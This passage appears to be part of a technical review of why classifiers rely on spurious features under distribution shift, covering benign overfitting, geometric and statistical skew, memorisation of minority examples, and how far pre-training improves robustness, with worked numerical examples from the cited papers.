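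C and the shifted error measure different things. Bombari and Mondelli show that if predictions and labels have mean zero and variance 1, the squared error on inputs with independently drawn core and spurious features is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). But a penalty also changes how large and how noisy the predictions are. In the table above, with 100 examples, C rises from 0 to 0.245 while the shifted error falls.

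Average accuracy on shifted data can also hide reliance on a cue. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a text classifier with ordinary training was right 87.0% of the time when a cue about actors agreed with the label and 57.4% when it contradicted the label. A classifier trained with invariant risk minimisation, which discourages reliance on relations that change between training environments, was right 72.6% and 67.1% of the time. Ordinary training still had the higher average across these two cases and texts without the cue, 73.4% to 70.4%, because its gains when the cue agreed with the label offset its losses when the cue contradicted it.

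### Fitting noisy labels exactly

With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution fits every label exactly, including the noise. Sometimes the harm from this noise still vanishes as the dataset grows, which researchers call *benign overfitting*. This requires a few high-variance directions that contain most of the signal, and a very large number of low-variance directions. The model fits the label noise using the low-variance directions. Because the noise is spread over so many of them, little of it lines up with any new input, so it has little effect on predictions.

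The many directions that vary only a little also act together like a ridge penalty on the others. For example, we can add 10,000 independent features, each with a variance of 0.0001, to c and s, with 100 training examples and no explicit penalty. The new features' variances add up to 1, and dividing by the number of examples gives an implicit penalty of about 0.01. The minimum-norm solution therefore gives c and s weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, as before.

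Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, ask what happens to such a model when the variances change. Let k be the number of high-variance directions and R the effective number of the others, defined as the square of the sum of their variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. If the variances are all equal, R is simply how many there are. Up to constant factors, the part of the error that comes from label noise is

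k/n + n/R.

If the shift multiplies the high variances by a and the low ones by b, this becomes

a·k/n + b·n/R.

A shift is *beneficial* if it lowers the error and *malignant* if it raises it. When both multipliers are below 1, the shift is beneficial, and when both are above 1, it is malignant. When one is above 1 and the other is below 1, the effect depends on the number of weakly varied directions. For example, with k = 10, n = 100, a = 2 and b = 0.1, the sum falls from 0.30 to 0.22 when R = 500, so the shift is beneficial. When R = 10,000, the sum rises from 0.11 to 0.20 and the shift is malignant, because there was hardly any noise left to remove in the low-variance directions. A simulation with 60 examples and ten high-variance directions showed the same change from beneficial to malignant as the number of features grew.

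The result assumes that the training data meet the conditions for benign overfitting, that the training and shifted covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors, and that the inputs' components along those eigenvectors are independent once rescaled to equal variance. Mallinar and colleagues focus on the noise term because the bias was negligible in their simulations under these conditions. The bias would not be negligible for a spurious feature like s, where it is the main problem.

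They also tested minimum-norm classifiers on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, which meets none of these assumptions exactly. Blurring the test images reduces their variance, and the classifiers did better on the blurred images than on the originals. Adding pixel noise raises the variance in the weak directions, and accuracy fell. When the test images were both blurred and noisy, the shift still helped classifiers trained on 500 images, because so few images left enough spare directions, but the added noise hurt those trained on 2,000. Neural networks followed the theory only when they had more input features than training examples, regardless of their number of parameters. The result is therefore little evidence about typical image networks, which train on far more images than each image has pixels.

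*Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of shared eigenvectors and allows any shifted covariance. It shows that ridge regression, even without a penalty, keeps its usual error rate as long as neither the variances in the main directions nor the overall size of the covariance in the weak directions grows by more than a constant factor. How the shifted variance is distributed among the weak directions does not matter, because when there are far more of them than training examples, the part of a new input that lies in those directions is almost orthogonal to the corresponding parts of the training inputs, whichever way it points.

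If the weak directions do grow, no choice of penalty fully corrects the error. In Tang and colleagues' example, the main directions have variance 1, about √n others have a variance of about 1/√n, and after the shift every direction has variance 1. The true weights lie entirely in the main directions. After the shift, a penalty λ well above 1/√n leaves a noise error of roughly σ²/(nλ²) and creates a bias of roughly λ²‖w*‖². The product of these terms doesn't depend on λ, so their sum cannot fall below 2σ‖w*‖/√n. A smaller penalty leaves an even larger noise error. Without the shift, the error can fall as fast as 1/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much after the shift.

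Regression on the main directions alone restores the 1/n rate here, but only because the weak directions contain no signal. With c and s, the same method would give weights of (½, ½), the same as if the two features were perfectly correlated.

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) examines how much the covariance can change before overfitting stops being benign. The usual measure of distance between two covariance matrices, the largest difference in variance along any direction, is a poor guide. Two sequences of matrices can be close by this measure, yet the error from label noise vanishes for one and approaches 17% of the noise variance for the other. A small absolute change in variance can be large relative to a small variance, so the paper works with the logarithms of the eigenvalues.

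### When accuracy before and after the shift move apart

Across many models and datasets, higher accuracy on the reference distribution goes with higher accuracy on shifted data, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels can reverse this pattern. If a wrong label contradicts the core features, a model can fit it only by using features irrelevant to the task, which they call *nuisance features*. Each additional mislabelled example may require more of them, so more data can improve the model's use of the core features while making it depend on more nuisance features.

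Their theorem considers a linear classifier that uses m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size, and a shift that moves only those features. Let γ be the average amount by which the shift pushes against the weights, with larger weights counting for more, and let ρ be the spread of each feature's shift around its mean. An input with a positive score of at most q, where q is less than mτγ, changes class with probability at least

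1 − exp(−(mτγ − q)² / (2mρ²M²)).

The combined push grows in proportion to m, but the random variation around it grows only as √m. Suppose every weight has size 0.1, γ and ρ are 1, and the score before the shift is 2. With 25 nuisance features, the average shifted score is −0.5 and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 39%. With 50 features, the average is −3 and the guaranteed minimum exceeds 99.9%.

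Sanyal and colleagues trained logistic regressions on simulated data with one core feature and 299 nuisance features, using a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 20% of labels flipped, larger datasets raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it on the shifted one. Without flipped labels, both accuracies rose.

They found the same reversal in neural networks. One task was to decide whether a coloured digit was below five. Among networks trained until they fitted every label, the two accuracies rose together with 0% or 15% label noise, but moved in opposite directions with 20% or 25%. The other task was to recognise objects in satellite images. Geographic region was the spurious feature, and each label had a 50% chance of being corrupted. They trained more than 400 models, and those that fitted all the noisy labels showed the reversal. Models trained on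 clean labels did not. Models that stopped short of fitting the noise didn't show it either, although their two accuracies were less closely related.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the shift opposes the fitted weights. Sanyal and colleagues are right that exact orthogonality is unlikely, but a shift unrelated to the weights will be nearly orthogonal to them when there are many features. In their simulations, the reversal was strong when the shift directly opposed the weights, but the usual positive relation returned as the angle approached 90 degrees.

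This also explains how their result fits with that of Tripuraneni and colleagues, who prove an exact *positive* linear relation between the errors before and after a shift, even with noisy labels. They study random-feature models of different widths, all trained without a penalty and wide enough to fit the training data exactly. Their shift changes the covariance of Gaussian inputs but keeps the total variance fixed, and it is not chosen to target a particular model's mistakes. If the shift moves variance towards directions that varied little in training, the slope is at least 1, so any reduction in error before the shift comes with at least as large a reduction after it. Noisy labels alone are therefore not enough to reverse the relation.

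*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) describes how networks trained on a synthetic task with some flipped labels first learn the signal and later memorise the noise. This is consistent with the weaker but still positive relation that Sanyal and colleagues found in models whose training was stopped early.

Memorisation can also help. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) studies linear models in which many features are rare and the shifted inputs combine rare features in new ways. The error from one such feature is roughly σ² ln d/m, where m is the number of training examples that contain it. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the noise formula σ²/(nv) from the start of the section. A feature that equals 1 in m of n examples and 0 in the rest has a mean square of v = m/n, so the formula gives σ²/m. The noise from a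 rare feature is therefore small if enough examples contain it, even if they are a tiny fraction of the dataset.

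## Why classifiers use a spurious feature when the core feature is enough

When a spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the core feature, the training data have no variation in the direction that would separate the two. A few counterexamples are enough to add that variation, and most real datasets contain some, such as photographs of cows on sand. Classifiers trained on these datasets often rely on the background anyway, even when the animal's shape determines every label.

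Nagarajan and colleagues reduce the puzzle to four points. The core feature c equals the label, ±1. The spurious feature s is also ±1 and agrees with the label in a share p of the training examples, which form the *majority*. The rest are the *minority*. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the direction of the max-margin classifier, which here is the shortest weight vector (w_c, w_s) with

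w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

The first condition comes from the majority and the second from the minority. The solution is (1, 0) for any p below 1, so training with one cow on sand gives the same solution as training with a thousand.

The max-margin classifier behaves differently on real images. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the MNIST handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They passed each image through 50,000 random features, enough to make the classes linearly separable, and appended a spurious feature with the value 100 or −100. The more strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label in training, the worse the classifier did on test images that reversed the correlation. They found similar results with two classes of CIFAR-10.

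These tasks rule out several easier explanations for why a classifier uses the spurious feature. The core features determine the label, and their distribution doesn't shift. The spurious feature is independent of the core features given the label. It takes only two values in training and has its own coordinate, so the classifier could ignore it.

### The geometric skew

The four points have no hard examples. In real data some examples lie close to the class boundary, and a large group is likelier than a small one to include very hard ones. Suppose the hardest majority example has a core value of 0.2 in the direction of its label, the hardest minority example has a core value of 1, and the two classes mirror each other. The conditions become

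0.2w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

A classifier that ignores s needs w_c = 5. The shortest solution is (1.67, 0.67), with a length of 1.8. It uses s to classify the majority and just enough of c to correct the minority. If s flips on the hardest majority example, the input becomes (0.2, −1) and its score is −0.33, which has the wrong sign.

To generalise this, let v_all be the shortest weights on the core features alone that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let v_min be the shortest that do so for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their lengths a *geometric skew*. With κ = ‖v_min‖/‖v_all‖ and a spurious feature of ±1, the informal version of their Theorem 1 states that

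1 − 2√κ ≤ w_s ≤ 1/κ − 1.

In the example, κ is 0.2, so the bounds on the weight are 0.11 and 4. The actual weight is 0.67. The derivation in the paper's appendix has κ² under the root where the theorem has κ, plus a term 1/(4‖v_all‖²), which gives a much tighter lower bound of 0.55.

Both bounds come from comparing the lengths of classifiers that fit every example. One such classifier has w_s = 1 and core weights 2v_min. The spurious feature gives the majority a margin of 1, which is enough as long as v_min puts none of them on the wrong side, and the minority's margin is 2 − 1 = 1. The squared length is 1 + 4‖v_min‖². A classifier with w_s below 1 needs a margin of at least 1 − w_s from the core features on every example, so its length is at least (1 − w_s)‖v_all‖. If v_all is long, such a classifier can be as short as the first only if w_s is near 1. The upper bound follows because the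 core features must give the minority a margin of 1 + w_s, while the total length cannot exceed ‖v_all‖.

Flipping s lowers a majority example's score by 2w_s, so majority examples with a margin of exactly 1 are misclassified once w_s exceeds ½. The informal bound guarantees this only for κ below 1/16, while the bound from the derivation guarantees it for κ up to about 1/4.

The theorem does not explain why κ should be small. Nagarajan and colleagues base this claim on experiments with MNIST and CIFAR-10, in which the norm of the max-margin weights grew as they added training examples. They suspect that it grew because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

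A dataset on obesity shows the effect without images or random features. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. Nagarajan and colleagues then selected a biased training set in which this feature matched the label for 581 people and contradicted it for 10. A classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of the test cases where the feature matched the label and 57.2% where it didn't.

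### Colours and camera glitches

The same reasoning applies when no visible cue correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs blue or green at random, making only about 20 of them green. A neural network's accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more when every test image was green.

The colour carried no information about the animal, but the difference between the blue and green channels did. In a blue image that difference is a slightly dimmed copy of the photograph, and in a green image it is the negative of that copy. A cat detector applied to the difference therefore works on the blue majority and gives reversed answers on the green minority. With 10% green images in training, the network was more robust.

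In the camera-glitch test, every CIFAR-10 training image had a line of the same brightness through its last colour channel, so the line did not vary in training and was unrelated to the label. Making the line brighter at test time, an out-of-support shift, lowered a network's accuracy by at least 27 points.

Their explanation is that the channel contained the object as well as the line. In a simplified version, the inputs are (y, y + g), where y = ±1 is the label and the glitch g is ±0.5, independently of y. The max-margin weights are (0.8, 0.4). The second weight is positive because the second coordinate also helps separate the classes. The score is 1.2y + 0.4g, so if g exceeds 3, every negative example gets a positive score.

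In a control experiment, the object was erased from the last channel, leaving only the line. Brightening the line then did no harm, as the explanation predicts. Random pixel noise did not cause the failure either, probably because it rarely aligns with the learned weights. Training on both vertical and horizontal lines made the network more robust.

### The statistical skew

The four points have no geometric skew, but gradient descent still puts weight on the spurious feature if it stops after a finite time. When the weights are zero, every example has the same influence on the gradient, so the first step is proportional to (1, 2p − 1). With p = 0.9, the spurious weight initially grows 80% as fast as the core weight.

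Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the run exactly for the exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps:

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt),  w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

For p = 0.9 this gives:

| Training time t | w_c | w_s | w_s/w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)). Its share shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing logarithmically. Nagarajan and colleagues call this dependence on group sizes a *statistical skew*. Their Theorem 2 extends the result to any of their easy tasks where the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The ratio of the spurious to the core part of the score falls as 1/ln t, times a factor that is zero at p = ½ and grows with p.

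This reliance causes no errors on the four points when s only flips sign, because w_c − w_s is always positive. At t = 1,000, the spurious feature would have to flip and also become about six times as large to cause an error. A smaller change can cause errors on examples whose core features give them low scores.

To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 MNIST images, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. They duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged, but it made the trained network more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature. The same happened on CIFAR-10. Even without duplicates, the CIFAR-10 network was not fully robust, which suggests that neural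 networks have further reasons to use spurious features.

### Memorising fewer examples

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) tested models of different sizes after weighting each group in the loss by the inverse of its frequency, so that all groups counted equally. Giving the minority more weight in this way would solve the problem if unequal group sizes were its only cause.

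On CelebA, where the label was blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, the narrowest image network tested reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training example fell below 40%, even though their average accuracy was higher. Logistic regression on random features showed the same pattern on Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 features and at most 57.6% for models that fitted all the training data.

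Reweighting fails in large models because they can separate the training data. The max-margin classifier depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights, so reweighting the examples doesn't change it.

To explain why this classifier uses the spurious feature, Sagawa and colleagues add many noise features to one core and one spurious feature. With enough noise features, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal, so a model can *memorise* an example by adding a multiple of its noise vector to the weights, which corrects that example's score and hardly affects the others.

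Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten of them in the minority. We treat their noise vectors as exactly orthogonal, each with squared length 100, so raising one example's score by m through its noise vector adds m²/100 to the squared length of the weights. The spurious feature is exactly ±1, and the core feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1.

A spurious weight of 1 gives all 990 majority examples a margin of 1. The ten minority examples have margins of −1, and raising them by 2 adds 10 × 4/100 = 0.4, for a total of 1.4. With a core weight of 1, half of all the examples have margins below 1, and raising those margins to 1 brings the total to about 6. No other core weight brings the total much below 5.

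In general, Sagawa and colleagues show that some classifier using only the spurious and noise features has squared length at most

γ₁² + γ₂ n_min/σ²_noise,

while every classifier using only the core and noise features has squared length at least

γ₃ n/σ²_noise.

Here n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the number of all examples, σ²_noise is the squared length of a noise vector, and the γs are constants. The first quantity is smaller if the minority is small enough. The paper's main theorem covers classifiers that mix both features, but only under extreme conditions. If at most one example in 2,001 is in the minority and the spurious feature has very little noise, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group accuracy of at most one third. In a similar setting, a model without noise features, trained with reweighting, has a worst-group accuracy above three quarters.

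In simulations, making the groups equal in size removed the harm caused by larger models, and so did replacing the spurious features with pure noise. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal should therefore work where reweighting fails. On CelebA, a large network trained on the 3.4% of the data that remained reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Its average accuracy, 88.9%, about matched that of the smallest network trained on all the data.

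### Large spurious features and perfect core features

Nagarajan and colleagues object that a noisy core feature makes the task too hard, because even an ideal classifier may then use the spurious feature. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combine a perfect core feature with noise features and find the same failure with fewer features than examples.

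In one experiment, the core feature equaled the label, the spurious feature was ±B, and each noise feature had variance 1. A linear model with 300 features was trained on 1,000 examples, with B = 10 and a spurious feature that matched the label 90% of the time. On test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40% even though the training loss was tiny.

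Because B is large, a classifier needs only a small weight to use the spurious feature. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 3,000 features and ten minority examples. Using only the core feature requires a weight vector with a squared length of 1. Using the spurious feature instead requires 1/B² = 0.01, plus about 10 × 4/3,000 = 0.013 to memorise the minority examples. The noise weights also disturb the other examples' scores, but doubling all the weights to compensate still gives a squared length of only about 0.1.

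Puli and colleagues attribute the problem to the max-margin rule letting some margins be much larger than others. In their setting, if there are fewer features than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin must use only the core feature. They therefore designed losses that penalise margins above a threshold, and these reduced reliance on spurious features in image and language tasks.

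In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whiten the inputs. This makes the variance equal in every direction, so the classifier can no longer use a large spurious feature with a smaller weight. They derive the weights that the whitened classifier approaches as the dataset grows, for data like those of Sagawa and colleagues, with more noise features than examples. If the core and spurious features each have noise of variance 0.01 before rescaling, and the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical score and the spurious feature about 0.02, regardless of the spurious feature's scale.

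The proof also shows that in this regime the whitened max-margin classifier gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. In the original coordinates, this classifier is the minimum-norm least-squares solution, X⁺y. Much of the failure in this setting therefore comes from the max-margin rule rather than from fitting every example.

In tests on features from trained networks, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. It made no clear difference on MultiNLI, a language task in which negation words are the spurious cue. Holstege and colleagues suggest that these words may not correspond to high-variance directions, in which case whitening would have little to correct.

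### When fitting every example rules out invariance

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that no rule for choosing among perfect fits always avoids the spurious feature, at least for linear classifiers that must work in every setting in a simple class.

Their training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. An input with label y is

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise,

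where μ_c is the core direction, μ_s is a spurious direction orthogonal to it, and θ differs between the environments. The learner knows which environment each example came from. The *robust error* of a classifier is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1, so a good classifier must be nearly orthogonal to μ_s.

Suppose θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and there are far more features than examples. The core direction is random, so the part of the weights orthogonal to all training inputs is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to μ_c and contributes almost nothing. The useful part is a weighted sum of the training inputs,

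w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ.

Each input from the first environment contains a component along μ_s, so an invariant classifier would need its coefficients on those inputs to add up to about zero. But because the inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other, a classifier fits an example with a positive margin mostly by giving it a positive coefficient. A classifier that fits all the examples therefore cannot cancel μ_s. If the spurious signal is strong enough compared with the core signal, the classifier's robust error is at least ½.

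In the settings that Wald and colleagues construct, the classifier μ_c is invariant and fits all the data, but the data do not contain enough information to find it among the other perfect fits. They choose the signal strengths and the number of features to make the task hard, though the theorem allows the required margin to be arbitrarily small. The theorem does not imply that every classifier that fits its training data must fail.

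Their alternative has two stages. The first stage uses half of the data to compute the average of yx in each environment, which gives w₁ ≈ μ_c + θ₁μ_s and w₂ ≈ μ_c + θ₂μ_s. The second stage uses the other half to choose a combination v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ that gives positive examples the same average score in both environments. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −½, the combination ½w₁ + w₂ cancels the spurious direction and leaves 1.5μ_c. The second stage chooses only two numbers, v₁ and v₂, which is too few to fit every example.

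In simulations with 900 examples, ordinary training and five methods designed to produce invariance all fitted the training data perfectly once there were enough features. The five methods then lost their advantage over ordinary training in robust accuracy, while the two-stage method stayed accurate. On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues added a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between backgrounds. The penalty stopped working for a standard classifier at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit all the training data. The penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average in the two-stage method, regardless of the number of features.

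The success of subsampling doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model that fits a small balanced subset need not fit the examples left out.

### What each explanation assumes

| Explanation | Core feature | Number of features | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Determines the label | Any | Shortest weights |
| Statistical skew (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Determines the label | Any | Finite training time |
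| Sagawa and colleagues | Noisy | Far more than examples | Shortest weights |
| Puli and colleagues | Determines the label | Can be fewer than examples | Shortest weights and a large spurious feature |
| Wald and colleagues | Noisy | Far more than examples | Fitting every example with a positive margin |

The three explanations based on the shortest weights agree that correcting a small minority adds little length to the weights, so the classifier can rely mostly on the spurious feature. They differ on why relying on the core feature would take longer weights. The reason may be hard examples, noise, or a core feature with a smaller scale than the spurious one. Statistical skew can occur without any of these, and duplicating minority examples removes it. Duplication doesn't remove the other four causes, because it leaves the set of distinct training points unchanged.

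*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds similar behaviour in neural networks. In its analysis of the start of training, a network learns the spurious feature faster than the core one if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α measures how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.9, this requires the spurious feature to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core one. The factor 2α − 1 has the same form as the one in the first gradient step on the four points.

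*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes how a two-layer network learns a task whose true rule is nonlinear. The network learns the spurious feature first and keeps it, and separate groups of neurons represent the spurious feature and the true rule. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature also suppresses learning of the true rule.

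There is evidence for memorisation too. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons that strongly affects a network's training accuracy on minority examples but hardly affects its accuracy on majority examples. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues argue that once a network has memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero, so training no longer drives it to learn a better rule. Their remedy detects memorisation from predictions on held-out data and adjusts the network's scores during training.

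## What pre-training can and cannot supply

In the linear theorem, pre-training can affect the result only through the component of the initial weights outside the reference subspace. If a core feature c and a spurious feature s always agree in the reference dataset, pre-training on other data where they vary separately can supply the right weights. Under squared loss, a single reference example where c and s disagree removes this influence.

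From this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesized that pre-training makes deep networks more robust only to shifts that introduce out-of-support inputs. Pre-training could help a model trained on daytime photographs handle night ones, but it would not correct a bias in the reference dataset.

### Effective robustness

Pre-trained models are often more accurate on both distributions, so high accuracy on shifted data does not by itself show that a model copes better with the shift. *Effective robustness* corrects for this. One first evaluates many models trained from scratch and fits a straight line to their accuracies:

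Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b.

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Its inverse stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which brings the points closer to a line. A model's effective robustness is its shifted accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts. If a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 60.2% for a reference accuracy of 80%. A pre-trained model with that reference accuracy and a shifted accuracy of 68% therefore has an effective robustness of 7.8 points.

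Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted such lines to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared them with 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set that closely resembles the original, no pre-trained model had an effective robustness above 1.80%. On ImageNet Sketch, some of them had substantial effective robustness. The largest model had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs, so more scale seems unlikely to close the gap on ImageNet-V2.

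### Four artificial shifts

These two test sets differ in many ways, so the researchers also built shifts whose type they knew in advance:

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | In-support |
| Label shift | 500 classes are rare and 500 common, in the ratio 1 to 4 | The frequencies are reversed | In-support |
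| Unseen tint | No tint | Random colour | Out-of-support |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support |

They fine-tuned two pre-trained versions of the same image transformer, CLIP and AugReg. Effective robustness was close to zero on the two in-support shifts and substantial on the two out-of-support shifts. They fitted the baseline to one architecture measured at different points during training, which takes less compute than training dozens of models but bases the line on a less varied set.

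The result depends on how far fine-tuning goes. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. When the researchers started from this classifier and used a low learning rate or few passes through the data, it kept substantial effective robustness, even to the spurious tint. But its accuracy was generally lower on both distributions, so a developer selecting for reference accuracy would reject those settings. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that models pre-trained on larger datasets show effective robustness during fine-tuning that vanishes at convergence. The linear theory predicts this loss in directions where the reference data determine the weights, but not in unconstrained directions.

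### Dividing natural shifts

For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the classifier mentioned earlier, which tells ImageNet images from shifted ones, and converted its output into a ratio of probability densities:

p_ref(x)/p_shift(x) = [p(ref | x)/p(shift | x)] · [p(shift)/p(ref)].

The last factor corrects for the number of images from each source. An image with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support.

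| Dataset | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures, cartoons) | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pre-trained models had much higher average effective robustness on out-of-support images than on in-support images. Out-of-support images are usually harder, which leaves more accuracy to gain, so the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images. The difference shrank but remained large. On ImageNet-V2, effective robustness was very low on both groups of images.

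The density ratio is a questionable measure of support because it compares two distributions, while support depends only on the reference distribution. An image that is common in the reference distribution still fails the test if it is more than five times as common after the shift. In the earlier example of an in-support shift, the share of cats photographed outdoors rises from 10% to 90%. The ratio for an outdoor cat is then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so even a perfect classifier would put these photographs in the out-of-support part.

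ImageNet-V2 shows another weakness of the method, which placed 81% of the dataset's images out of support even though the researchers found samples from the two parts difficult to tell apart. They suggest that models do worse on ImageNet-V2 because its images are harder, rather than because they require extrapolation. This explanation is plausible, and they hypothesize only that pre-training *can* help with out-of-support inputs. But it means that the split alone is not enough to predict when pre-training will help.

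### From a subspace to a network

A deep network has no fixed reference subspace. Applying the theorem directly to pixels gives the wrong prediction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and ImageNet has over a million images, which almost certainly span the whole pixel space. The initial weights of a linear classifier on those pixels would then make no difference under any shift, including the shift to sketches.

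Pre-training changes the features that a network computes and uses to classify. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that it could supply features that are insensitive to lighting. The last layer would then receive similar inputs for night and day photographs. In the theorem, by contrast, the features stay fixed, and the initial weights supply a guess about the features that never varied in training.

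Pre-training could in principle also help with in-support shifts by enlarging the core feature, since a linear classifier relies less on a spurious feature when the core feature has a larger scale. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that pre-training cannot correct a bias in networks. The support for that claim comes from the experiments.

Pre-training can also make a model sensitive to features that are irrelevant to the new task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in which a model pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, while a model trained only on CIFAR-10 was not particularly sensitive to them. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10.

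### When counterexamples are few

One in-support shift did not fit the pattern. Pre-trained models showed greater effective robustness to the spurious tint when 90% of the reference images, instead of 50%, had the colour of their class. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this shift is "close" to out-of-support, so pre-training may help a model learn from the few randomly tinted images.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in language. They trained models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In the training set, MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, but 727 of the 393,000 pairs are clear counterexamples. The test set, HANS, includes pairs for which word overlap gives the wrong answer. A BERT model trained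 from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance. The pre-trained version scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pre-trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%.

To find out where the gain came from, researchers removed counterexamples from the training set, starting with the pairs that shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4%, most pre-trained models were near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause a similar drop. Pre-training had therefore made the models better at learning from counterexamples, rather than teaching them to ignore word overlap.

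Some counterexamples are harder to learn from than others. In a second task, recognising paraphrases, the training set had 247 counterexamples among 364,000 pairs. On a test set of similar counterexamples, the model trained from scratch scored 40.6% and pre-trained BERT-base scored 36.1%. The sentences in this test set are longer and more complex than those in HANS, which come from a handful of templates. Even models fine-tuned directly on 11,990 such pairs struggled to reach 90%.

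Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while accuracy on the challenging sets kept rising until about the tenth. Gradient descent behaves this way along directions in which the training data vary only a little, because the data determine the correct weights but gradient descent approaches them slowly.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that these results resemble their exception at 90%. They think pre-training can help somewhat by extrapolating from the counterexamples, but does not remove the bias. This is reasonable for 727 pairs among 393,000, but less convincing for the tint, because 10% of ImageNet is more than 100,000 images and their own cats-and-dogs example of an in-support shift has the same 90% bias. Without a rule for how few counterexamples a shift must have to count as "close" to out-of-support,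 almost any gain from pre-training is consistent with the hypothesis.

Newer studies mostly agree that pre-training helps with unfamiliar inputs more reliably than with bias. Naganuma et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, find that larger models and larger pre-training datasets improve performance on shifted data. However, *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) finds that large pre-training datasets do not always make models robust after fine-tuning. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audits worst-group performance in 194 models and concludes that scaling alone does not mitigate bias.

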